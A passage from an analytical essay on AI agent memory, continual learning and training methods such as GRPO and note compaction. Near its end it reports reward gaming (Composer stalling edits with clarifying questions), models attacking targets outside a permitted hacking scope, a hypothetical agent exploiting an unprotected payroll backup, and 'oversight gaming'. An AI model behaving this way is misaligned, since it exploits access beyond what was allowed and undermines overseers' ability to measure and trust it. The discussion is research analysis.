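*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) covers a much wider range of jobs. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and engineering. Each task has five levels, and the agent must pass each level to unlock the next. Later levels are new assignments for the same role that draw on what the agent learned in earlier ones, such as how to use an application or what a client prefers. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

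Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold, clearing 47.7% of the levels and finishing all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex cleared 33.2% of the levels. In these runs, an agent that failed a level received feedback and could submit once more. This raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points over a single submission without feedback.

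These numbers show less about learning than the benchmark's name suggests. The 5.3 points measure the value of a correction and a second try at the same assignment, plus any later levels this unlocked. The agents kept their memory in both versions, so the comparison can't show what memory added. The locked levels also make a low score hard to interpret. If an agent passes each level with probability p, whatever it has done before, the expected share of levels it clears is

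(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

With p = 0.75 this comes to 46%, and the chance of finishing all five levels is 0.75⁵, or 24%. Those figures are very close to Opus 5's, so an agent that learned nothing could have produced much the same result if the levels were equally hard. If later levels are harder, Opus 5 may have learned enough to keep pace with them. Running the same agents with their memory erased between levels would help show whether they learned from earlier ones.

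### Research tasks: a faster start, but about the same finish

A November benchmark included that comparison. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. In one series, the agent forecast electricity data from different stations and at different time intervals. A "persistent" agent kept its conversation, code and results from one problem to the next, while a "reset" agent started again each time.

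Qin and colleagues measured the quality of the final solution and also how soon good solutions appeared. For the second measure, they took the best score so far at each moment and averaged it over the time allowed:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

B is the time budget, and best(t) is the highest score of any solution up to time t, or zero before the first valid one. Suppose two agents with a 30-minute budget both end up with 80 points, but one gets there after 3 minutes and the other after 15. The first has U = 80 × 27/30 = 72 and the second has U = 80 × 15/30 = 40.

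| Agent's model | Final score after resets | Change in final score with memory | Change in U with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. The agents with memory led by 24 points on average a quarter of the way through the time allowed, and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

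Most of the benefit came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. With memory, Kimi K3 got there 9.2 minutes earlier, and at a score of about 70 points, that alone adds roughly 21 points of U (70 × 9.2/30), which is Kimi K3's whole gain. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at the first valid solution and subtracted its score, the advantage disappeared for every agent. The agents had learned to get a working program faster, perhaps by reusing their old code, but they were no better at improving it.

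The smaller gains may also be partly chance, because Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison three times, its gain in U varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its overall gain of 6.1. In the artificial data series, though, four of the five agents had a bigger advantage on each later problem than on the first. This is some evidence that useful experience builds up, at least over five problems.

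The researchers also tested whether the content of the memories mattered. In one series, agents started every problem in a fresh session and received only "insight cards", on which an agent had recorded its claims, the evidence for them and when they applied. Some agents received cards from the same series and others from an unrelated one. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of four models, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but those models then took longer to find good solutions. Final scores hardly changed or got worse. In one run, very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of forecasting model than it might otherwise have chosen.

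### How far the gains depend on luck and order

When an agent writes notes after each task, early good or bad luck can have a lasting effect. If it misunderstands its third task and saves the wrong lesson, the note may mislead it on the thirtieth. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measured this by running the same experiments three times. The experiments tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks, such as finding an item in an online shop. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures. The agents mostly used GPT-5-mini.

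In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Many published gains from memory are no bigger than that and come from a single run.

Task order mattered even more. On WebArena, the largest of the browsing benchmarks without pictures, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3% when the tasks came in their usual order. If memory had no effect, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points on average. The usual order happens to run from easy to hard, since the agent without memory has a success rate of about 75% on the early tasks and under 40% on many later ones. An agent can therefore build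 up sound notes on easy tasks before it needs them for hard ones, but users of a deployed agent won't order their requests by difficulty.

Ye and colleagues read the notes to find out what had gone wrong. Many recommended using an application's programming interface, which is generally sensible, but these agents could only click and type in a browser. The model that wrote the notes had no information about this restriction. Giving it a clearer description of the environment, along with feedback and the marking criteria, recovered 31% of the lost performance, but the cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

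### Storing, finding and revising

A note is useful only if the agent saved the right thing, finds it at the right moment and updates it when the facts change. Agents fail at each step often enough to help explain the small gains in these benchmarks.

Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, illustrates the first step with an example from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), in which a newer model kept far fewer notes than an older one but made far more progress. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the details. Several versions of Claude played *Pokémon Red*, an adventure game in which the player earns eight badges. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, recording battles, items and conversations indiscriminately. Many of the files soon went out of date, and the model spent much of its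 effort searching them and earned only one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept 9 files, containing only plans, strategies and rules of the game that it had tested, and earned four badges. Lorica gives the number of files as 10, which is probably a slip or a rounded figure, since both 杨 and the headline of 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) give 9.

Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would presumably have played better even without notes, so the contrast doesn't show that better notes produced the extra badges. The reports don't include scores for either model with its memory erased, which would be needed to separate the effect of the notes from that of the stronger model.

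An agent can store useful notes and still fail to retrieve them. Lorica describes an example in what appears to be a result from Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which agents meet some puzzles again after solving others. The scaffold had stored a correct rule for every recurring puzzle, but it selected six memory entries before the puzzle was available, so it could not know which would be relevant. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 occasions (26%).

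Agents can also overlook information they have already found. In the medical series of *Continual Learning Bench*, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The latest study lacked the data that defined 28 of those groups, but earlier studies had covered some of the missing traits. The agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate.

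Better organisation can make notes easier to find. Anthropic tested a wiki, a set of linked pages that a model writes about its material, on 25 questions about a company's documents. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria with a wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. The wiki gave no clear benefit on another set of questions, where one document usually contained the answer. Writing and maintaining a wiki also takes computation.

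An agent that never revises its notes can do worse than one with no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test called TEPA, in which facts that an agent has stored are later reversed. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, one that only added to its memory scored 0.21, and one that retired out-of-date memories scored 0.95. Bronsdon had run into the problem at work, when an agent reported that an approval was still pending a week after Bronsdon had dealt with it.

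Anthropic's remedy is "dreaming", in which an idle model rereads the logs of past sessions and corrects or reorganises its notes. In the Pokémon game, Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept repeating the same mistake because it followed the note. During dreaming, it checked the note against the original log and corrected it, and it then got through that part of the game. An agent that had kept only its notes, and not the log, would have had nothing to check them against.

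The company Hatchery goes further and lets the agent search its logs directly. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) reports that this beat specialised memory systems on the main memory benchmarks and worked better with stronger models. It also reports that dreaming added nothing for those models. Hatchery has a product to sell, but the result agrees with the success of full history in *Continual Learning Bench*. In both cases, the agent can wait until it has a question to answer before deciding what matters.

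### Do newer models use memory better?

Newer models seem to write better notes. 杨 describes how Anthropic gave several versions of Claude the database questions from *Continual Learning Bench*. Sonnet 4.6 saved untested guesses. Opus 5 was the first to learn properly from its mistakes, and its notes contained rules it had checked, earlier answers and warnings about traps in the data. The newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained a great deal from their memory. Opus 5.5 also finished the Pokémon game while keeping a short, up-to-date set of notes.

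In a test by Letta, which makes software for agents with memory, one rule appeared in three places and needed updating in all of them. Strong models such as Opus 5 removed the old versions, while weaker ones made small edits that left contradictions.

Older models sometimes struggled more because of poor habits than because they lacked ability. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in an Anthropic experiment. These models sometimes had to be told to read their notes, test their assumptions and save only what they had verified. Stronger models often did better with a broad goal. 杨 notes that telling a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory. Developers may therefore underestimate a model's ability to learn if they test it with instructions that suited an earlier one.

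But better notes haven't always led to better results. In the research tasks, Opus 5 did slightly worse with memory than without it, while the older Sonnet 4.6 gained 7.6 points. Ye and colleagues saw something similar with web browsing. In an earlier experiment, ReasoningBank had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 46.7% to 53.9%, but GPT-5-mini reached 55.3% on the same tasks with a newer scaffold and no memory. A stronger agent can often work out for itself what a weaker one has to remember. Memory should stay valuable for information that an agent can't work out, such as the sales figures that the furniture company deletes every year.

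In these tests, the agents mostly learned about a particular database, opponent or set of puzzles. Lorica points out that a stored procedure can make familiar work cheaper without helping with unfamiliar work. An experiment that changed the weights had a much larger effect on new puzzles. Training a 9-billion-weight model under the guidance of a stronger one raised its success rate on them from about 18% to 62%, although part of that gain came from learning to operate the scaffold.

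## Experience kept in context or trained into weights: a direct comparison

An agent that always works in the same place, such as one code repository or database, can keep records of past attempts in its context, or its developer can use those attempts to continue training its weights. Most studies test only one of these methods, and they use different tasks and models, so their results are hard to compare. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested both with the same model, tasks and feedback. The average success rate was 28.8% with neither method, 37.0% with training, 49.4% with past attempts kept in context, and 51.6% with both.

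### How the experiment works

The model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 9 billion weights and worked on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, 21 jobs in simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries for a financial database. Tasks within an environment have a lot in common, so an agent that learns how the apps work on one job can use that knowledge on the next. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran each environment's tasks in five random orders, giving 20 streams.

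On each task, the agent makes 16 separate attempts with the same context and weights. A grader marks every attempt and returns some feedback, such as how many tests passed. The agent then adapts and makes at least one more round of 16 attempts for extra experience. Only the first round counts towards the score:

S = (1/N) Σⱼ (successes in the first round of task j) / 16

N is the number of tasks. The agent is scored on each task before adapting to it, so any gain over the stateless baseline has to come from earlier tasks.

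In the context method, the scaffold places complete past attempts before the new task, including every action, every result and the grader's feedback, up to about 76,000 tokens. It doesn't summarise them or search for relevant ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four versions, which differed in two ways. They kept either only successes or the best attempt from each round, even if it had failed. When the space ran out, they either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones. The version with the highest average kept only successes and stopped adding new ones when the space ran out.

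The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the others in its round:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward for the round. Training makes the model's choices more likely where A is positive and less likely where it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, then r̄ is 0.25, so each success has A = 0.75 and each failure has A = −0.25. If all 16 fail, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the round.

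GRPO did not change the original weights here. It trained a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, which adjusts a large table of weights W by adding the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + UV

U has 32 columns and V has 32 rows. If W were a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it would contain about 16.8 million weights, while U and V together would contain about 262,000.

When an agent used both methods, GRPO trained the model on attempts it had made with earlier attempts in its context. The training feedback therefore applied to both how the model used those earlier attempts and how it did the task.

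### Results in four environments

The table shows average success rates. The last two columns use the version of the context method with the highest overall average.

| Environment | No adaptation | GRPO only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Simulated apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
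| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context alone achieved 29% of the possible improvement, GRPO alone 12%, and the two together 32%. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose the best version after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its score, but even the worst version averaged 43.5%, well above GRPO alone.

The evidence that GRPO improves on the best context version is weaker. It raised the success rate in 14 of the 20 streams, which would happen about 6% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Four of the five losses were in the simulated apps. GRPO helped more when the context included failed attempts and stopped growing once it was full, raising the success rate in all 20 streams by an average of 6.3 points, but from a lower starting point.

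Context had no advantage over GRPO on the database. Records that included failures didn't improve the success rate, which stayed at about 28%. This may be because each faulty query had its own mistake, so knowing the database's layout was only part of what was needed to fix it. Another possible reason is that the stream was twice as long as the others, which gave GRPO more tasks to train on, while one version of the context was full after about 16 of the 44 tasks. If length was the reason, training might also catch up elsewhere in a deployment that lasted for hundreds of tasks.

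Most of the benefit from context evidently came from a few worked examples rather than a growing store of experience. Attempts at fixing xarray were so long that one version of the agent had room for only about three earlier tasks, and it stopped adding more near the start of the stream. It solved 35.6% of the tasks, compared with 13.4% without adaptation. A version that kept replacing old attempts with newer ones solved 39.4%.

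Some of that benefit did not depend on information about xarray. After one set of runs, Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the original model records that agents had collected in other environments. Records from the apps, the laboratory and the database all raised its success rate on xarray, though they contained nothing about the library's code. They may have shown the model how to finish an attempt and submit it, since many of its attempts without records ended with no submission. Records from other environments made the model worse at the simulated apps, so old records can also hurt an agent's performance in a new setting.

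### Less exploration, but also less checking

With past attempts in context, the agent searched xarray's code less, looked around the laboratory less and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. Its successful attempts also became shorter. This is what one would expect if the agent no longer had to rediscover how its environment works.

But it also skipped steps that depended on the task at hand. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a repair without running a query first. On the last task of one stream, the agent had to count loans to holders of gold cards and of other cards. In all 16 attempts with context, it submitted without running a query. The unadapted agent and the agent with GRPO alone ran a query first in every attempt.

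None of those attempts passed, with or without a query. In the ones Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the counts were right, but the grader required the larger group in the first row, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. Running a query could not have revealed that. The example is good evidence that context changed the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the change did any harm.

Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. The share of database attempts in which the agent ran a query fell at first, as it did with context alone, then rose towards the unadapted agent's level. In the other environments, the agent more often reran the same test after editing code, read data back after changing it, or inspected a substance while heating it. It did not resume its earlier searching, so it kept the time it had saved.

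In one task, the agent had to divide a $119 electricity bill among four people and request payment from three of them. With context alone, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts. In one failed attempt, it requested $31.25 from each person and submitted immediately. With GRPO added, it succeeded in all 16. In the successful attempt that the paper describes, the agent calculated 119 ÷ 4 = $29.75, sent the requests and read them back. But it read anything back in only about 7 of the 16 attempts, so checking can't fully explain the improvement.

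Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects shortcuts because it rewards success on the current task, whereas a record shows only what worked on an earlier one. Forcing agents to check their work, or preventing them from doing so, would show whether the checks mattered, but the researchers did neither. On another database task, the agent with context and GRPO always ran a query and passed 2 of 16 attempts, while a version with a different kind of training never ran one and passed 6.

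An agent can also recover some caution without any change to its weights. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. An AI judge traced 52% of them to a stored lesson the agent had followed, and the most common problem was that the lesson was wrong. In a simulated home, for instance, one lesson was that a task ended once an object was next to a lit lamp, but the record it was drawn from contradicted this.

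Lee and colleagues then linked each lesson to the record it came from and told the agent to look there when a lesson seemed doubtful or incomplete. Average success rose from 87.0% with the lessons alone to 90.2%, compared with 79.5% without memory. The agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it could normally solve, down from 6.5%. When rerun without memory, it failed 9.7% of such tasks, so many failures that seem to be caused by memory are probably due to chance.

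### What training feedback did and did not shape

In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, experience kept in context produced a larger gain than experience trained into weights. This fits Soares's expectation that abilities will come from outside training, but only in a limited way. The records were mostly about one library, laboratory or set of apps. Gradient training did not act on them, but grading helped determine which ones were kept. The best version of the context included only attempts that had passed, which is what Byrnes calls selection by outside evidence.

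Soares warns that training may not be able to correct behaviour that depends on abilities from elsewhere, but in the combined results it did. GRPO took eight small steps per task, and over a stream of tasks these changed how the model used information that training had not supplied. This worked because skipping a check sometimes led to a failure that the grader could detect. GRPO would have had no signal for correcting a bad habit that didn't affect the reward.

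Most deployed agents don't have such a reliable grader. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested a much noisier signal. They trained a model to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. After training with GRPO on successive years of reports, the model became worse at predicting both past and future years. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-reasoned prediction, so GRPO can reinforce the wrong reasoning.

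Model size may also matter, and Mirtaheri and colleagues tested only one small model. A stronger model might check its work without further training, particularly if its developer had already used reinforcement learning to teach it to use tools, and it might learn more from the same records. The main experiments used streams of 21 to 44 closely related tasks, and a smaller follow-up used two longer streams. Combining context with GRPO again did best in the follow-up, though each result came from a single task order.

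### Cases where training does better

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. The agent, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, had to follow several rules in its instructions while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three tries and learned from each one. Across 100 of these contests, the researchers compared three methods of training an adapter with simply putting feedback from earlier contests in the agent's context.

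| Method | Contests in which the agent kept to its rules |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% |
| Feedback in context | 24.1% |
| Training with REINFORCE++ | 43.9% |
| Training with PPO | 49.0% |
| Training with self-distillation | 75.2% |

In self-distillation, a copy of the model acts as a teacher. It receives extra information, such as feedback or an example of a successful answer, and training moves the model's predictions towards the teacher's. The final scores include contests the agent had already trained on, but it also reached 61.2% on later contests it had not yet encountered, compared with 28.3% when experience was kept in context.

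The context in this test was much less informative than the one Mirtaheri and colleagues used. It was limited to 20,000 tokens and contained the attacker's messages, the verdicts and some feedback, but not the agent's replies. So the agent had many examples of attacks but no full example of how to resist one. The teacher in self-distillation did receive the agent's successful replies. Part of the gap may come from this difference in information rather than from where the agent stored it.

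The task may also suit training better, because the agent already had the rules in its instructions and mainly needed a stronger tendency to follow them under pressure. But self-distillation isn't always the best way to train an agent. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, self-distillation alone averaged 27.1%, slightly below no adaptation. Combining it with context helped in two versions and hurt in the other two.

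*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training a small model with an automated search for a better scaffold, and found that the better method can depend on the subject. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, a better scaffold matched the best result from training with only about 6% as many attempts, not counting the computation for designing scaffolds. In competition mathematics, scaffold search scored 0.42%, compared with 15.42% for training. The untrained model ran out of space on 96% of its answers, and new instructions and limits couldn't fix this. After a short period of training, the same kind of search began to help, and alternating between training and search raised the score to 24.79%.

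These results suggest that context helps most when an agent lacks information about its surroundings or an example of a good procedure, and that training helps most when the model has a bad habit that instructions can't overcome. The evidence comes from a few small models, and the division is rough, since the records in context also changed the agent's habits.

A model that keeps its experience as text can lose what it gained when the work changes. Harrington and colleagues used one method to rewrite a model's prompt for a series of unrelated subjects. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back after the method adapted the prompt to biology. A developer could avoid this loss by saving a separate prompt for each subject, as long as the agent could tell which one it needed.

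Training can cause a loss that is harder to reverse. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and then tried to teach it to check facts. When they had used ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model's fact-checking accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. When they had instead improved the prompt and the weights together, the model learned fact-checking about as well as a copy that hadn't been trained on mathematics. The weights had changed less, apparently because the prompt held some of the mathematics-specific information.

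Notes are also easier to oversee than weights. People can read an agent's notes and delete a bad one, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that a change to the weights leaves no record of which fact it replaced. Someone could delete the whole adapter that GRPO trained, but could not remove just one bad lesson from it.

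## Reinforcement learning on tool use, search and note-taking

Soares expected many of an AI's gains to come from outside gradient training, where training might be unable to correct them. The main reply is that developers now train models while the models search, run programs and summarise their own contexts. Training can then shape the ways a deployed model gains ability, as it did on a small scale when GRPO got an agent to check its work again. How well this answers Soares depends on what the rewards measure and when they arrive.

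### From prompting to whole episodes

The ReAct loop, which METR compared with Claude Code, began in 2022 as a way to prompt a frozen model. The prompt contained a few worked examples that alternated between reasoning and searching, using each search result in the next round of reasoning, until they reached an answer, and the model continued the pattern. Its skill at searching came from pretraining and the examples, because nobody had trained it by scoring its searches.

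Toolformer, in 2023, added tool calls to training data. The model inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, such as a calculation just before a percentage, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on that text. This filter gave feedback on single calls but not on plans, so a search that was useless by itself but led to the right second search would have failed the test.

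Reinforcement learning can score a whole episode, meaning everything the agent does from receiving a task to finishing it. OpenAI (2025) trained its o3 and o4-mini models this way to decide when and how to use tools. It also trained deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, using what *Introducing deep research* calls "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". Some of the tasks had known answers. For the more open-ended ones, OpenAI wrote rubrics (lists of marking criteria), and another model did the grading. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the project's leaders argue that the most powerful agents will probably depend on this kind of training.

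Developers' reports from 2026 describe what models can do with notes more clearly than how they learned it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes across context windows in Codex and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. The announcement doesn't state whether OpenAI scored the notes during reinforcement learning. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is even more general. It describes reasoning models learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Anthropic reports that keeping notes in files helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8 in the card game Slay the Spire. Training on note-taking could explain that difference, but so could a general improvement in the model.

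### How a final reward reaches an earlier note

The reward for an attempt may arrive hundreds of steps after the search or note that determined it. Working out which steps deserve the credit is called credit assignment. GRPO does this very crudely, by giving every step in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average.

Suppose a developer gives the database agent a practice question about cancelled accounts and lets it try four times. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The agent answers correctly twice, so its average reward is 0.5.

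| What the agent did | Reward | Credit for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the codes, noted that 7 means cancelled, used the note | 1 | +0.5 |
| Did the same, after a pointless search | 1 | +0.5 |
| Noted the code correctly, then miscounted | 0 | −0.5 |
| Guessed the code | 0 | −0.5 |

Training makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely, including the pointless search, and those in the third less likely, including a perfectly good note. These mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts. If half of all attempts include the note, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with it and 40% without it, the note's average credit is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, while the average for a search that makes no difference is zero. But each individual credit is still +0.5 or −0.5, so the developer needs roughly 100 attempts with the note before an average of 0.1 is clearly distinguishable from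 chance.

The same method works when an agent replaces its context with a summary partway through. The scaffold splits the attempt into pieces, and the agent starts each new piece with only a summary of what came before. If the summary leaves out the meaning of code 7, the final answer will more often be wrong, and the low reward applies to the summary as well as the answer, so nobody has to grade the summary separately.

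### MemAgent: learning what to keep

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train models to answer questions about documents far longer than their context. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps a memory of at most 1,024 tokens in ordinary text, which it overwrites after each passage. After the last passage, it answers the question using only the memory. Training gives every token in every memory update the same credit as the final answer.

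The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The questions required the model to combine facts from different places in the document.

| Model | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7 billion weights | 81.3 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| MemAgent, 14 billion weights | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, ordinary context | 52.3 | 32.8 | 1.6 | Not tested |
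| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, million-token context | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |

A document of 3.5 million tokens takes 700 rewrites. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping a fact from the first passage, the fact would survive to the end with probability 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. The trained models must therefore lose needed facts in far fewer than 1% of rewrites. They learned this skill on documents of only about 60,000 tokens, or 12 passages, so it carried over to far longer ones.

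Reinforcement learning contributed much of this. Without it, a model using the memory routine did better than the plain model, but its accuracy fell substantially as the documents got longer. On a second group of tests, which included novels and scientific papers, the routine without training helped very little or lowered scores. With training, the smaller model averaged 48.2% on those tests, compared with 34.7% for the original model.

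MemAgent is a clear case of a model applying a trained skill to new content. The rewards taught the model to keep whatever would help it answer, and in the test it kept facts from documents it had not seen in training. But the questions in the main test were made the same way as some of the training questions, and the memory lasts only until the model has answered. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) describes a research agent with more freedom to manage its own memory. The scaffold notifies the agent when its memory is too long, and the agent uses a clean-up tool to select what to keep.

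### Training a coding model to summarise its own work

Companies have applied the same idea to commercial coding agents. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), OpenAI introduced its first model "natively trained" to continue through several context windows by compacting its history. OpenAI had seen it work on a single task for more than 24 hours, but did not report how much the training improved the model's summaries of its history.

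Cursor has published such a comparison. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain that Composer works until its context reaches a set length, then the scaffold asks it for a summary. The model has some space to think about what to include. It then continues from the summary, its plan and the list of remaining tasks, and may repeat this process several times in one episode. In training, the final reward applies to everything the model wrote along the way, including the summaries.

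Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully written summarisation prompt that was thousands of tokens long and had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. That prompt produced summaries averaging over 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Training halved the errors that compaction caused on hard programming tasks from Cursor's own benchmark.

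In one task, an early version of Composer had to make the 1993 computer game Doom run on a simulated processor. The task took 170 turns, and at one point the model summarized more than 100,000 tokens of work in about 1,000. It noted that the simulator used its own numbers for basic operations such as reading a file, so standard software would fail. It also noted that the program still crashed before producing a picture, and suggested where to look next. Training had rewarded the model for passing on information that helped it finish, and in this case that information included an oddity of one particular simulator. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer is now at version 2.5, which follows the training recipe for version 2.

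### Putting deployment experience back into the weights

Practice tasks can't include everything an agent will meet after release. A developer can narrow the gap by continuing to train the model on real use, as Cursor does with Composer every few hours. Jackson and colleagues tested the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Edits from the further-trained version stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

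Speed also matters because, if Cursor waited longer, it would be training the current model on users' reactions to an older one, and would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helped. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Even the habits and oddities of one company's code could then influence training, though only by affecting users' reactions.

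Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, start instead from an agent's stored records. The agent keeps its past attempts, sorted by the skill they involve, together with successful demonstrations by a stronger model. From time to time, the system trains a small set of added weights to imitate the useful actions. This is supervised fine-tuning on examples rather than reinforcement learning. The system then compares the updated model without its records to the original model with them, on examples it had set aside. It removes the records for a skill from retrieval only if

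A_W − A_M ≥ δ and A_W > α

where A_W is the updated model's score, A_M is the original model's score with its records, δ is the required difference (which can be slightly negative) and α is a minimum score. A skill that fails the test keeps its records.

On six benchmarks, the full system scored 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points higher than a frozen model with the same stored experience. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 82.1% to 90.3%. The trained model succeeded on 85.1% of them without stored records, so training had moved some of the experience into the weights, but the records still helped.

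Removing records too early lowered performance. In an experiment with 600 records for a question-answering benchmark, the score fell from 71.1 to 66.8 when nearly all of them were removed straight after training. Removing only the 331 selected by ENGRAM's test gave a score of 70.9. ENGRAM is a practical way to use gradient training on knowledge that began as notes. But Yang and colleagues used benchmarks rather than a live service, and their test checks only whether the model can still do the task. They warn that the training can also carry mistakes, biases and private information from the records into the weights, where deleting a record no longer removes them.

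### What the rewards leave out

Most training in note-taking happens in practice environments before release, so it rewards the agent for taking notes well, not for each discovery it later makes. If the company never retrains the agent, those discoveries get no training feedback.

Success is also easier to measure than good conduct when setting rewards. Suppose the database agent finds that a backup copy of the payroll table has no access controls. It saves a note that the copy is a quick way to answer questions about staff, and its answers are correct. If this happened in training and the grader checked only the answers, the reward would strengthen the habit of saving and using such notes. To discourage the habit, the developer would have to anticipate the problem and grade how the agent got its information.

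Developers do try to shape this kind of conduct. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack something outside the permitted target. Simple rewards for success would encourage such attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

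A reward may also come too late to be useful. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users would then react less often, though each reaction would concern a finished piece of work. Persistent notes make the delay much longer. An agent might save a misleading note in March that causes no trouble until May. If each training episode covers one session, the note's later effects don't change the reward. A developer could design episodes that run over many sessions, much as MemAgent applies its reward to many earlier contexts. Each episode would cost more to run, and the developer would have to spread a single reward over even more steps.

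A model may also learn to exploit its grader. Deep research's training used another model to grade open-ended reports, so an agent could have earned credit for whatever that model tended to score highly. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code it edited, and it couldn't lose marks for code it hadn't written. So besides the broken tool calls, it learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

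Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because users who want something done will notice them and so alert developers to the flaw. This is convincing for tricks that annoy people, but less so for a change that users like but that makes their code harder to maintain a year later. User reactions also wouldn't necessarily reveal why a model behaved well. OpenAI now measures "metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how people or programs will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what a test is meant to measure. Both measures depend on the model writing its reasoning down.

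### Could general habits be enough?

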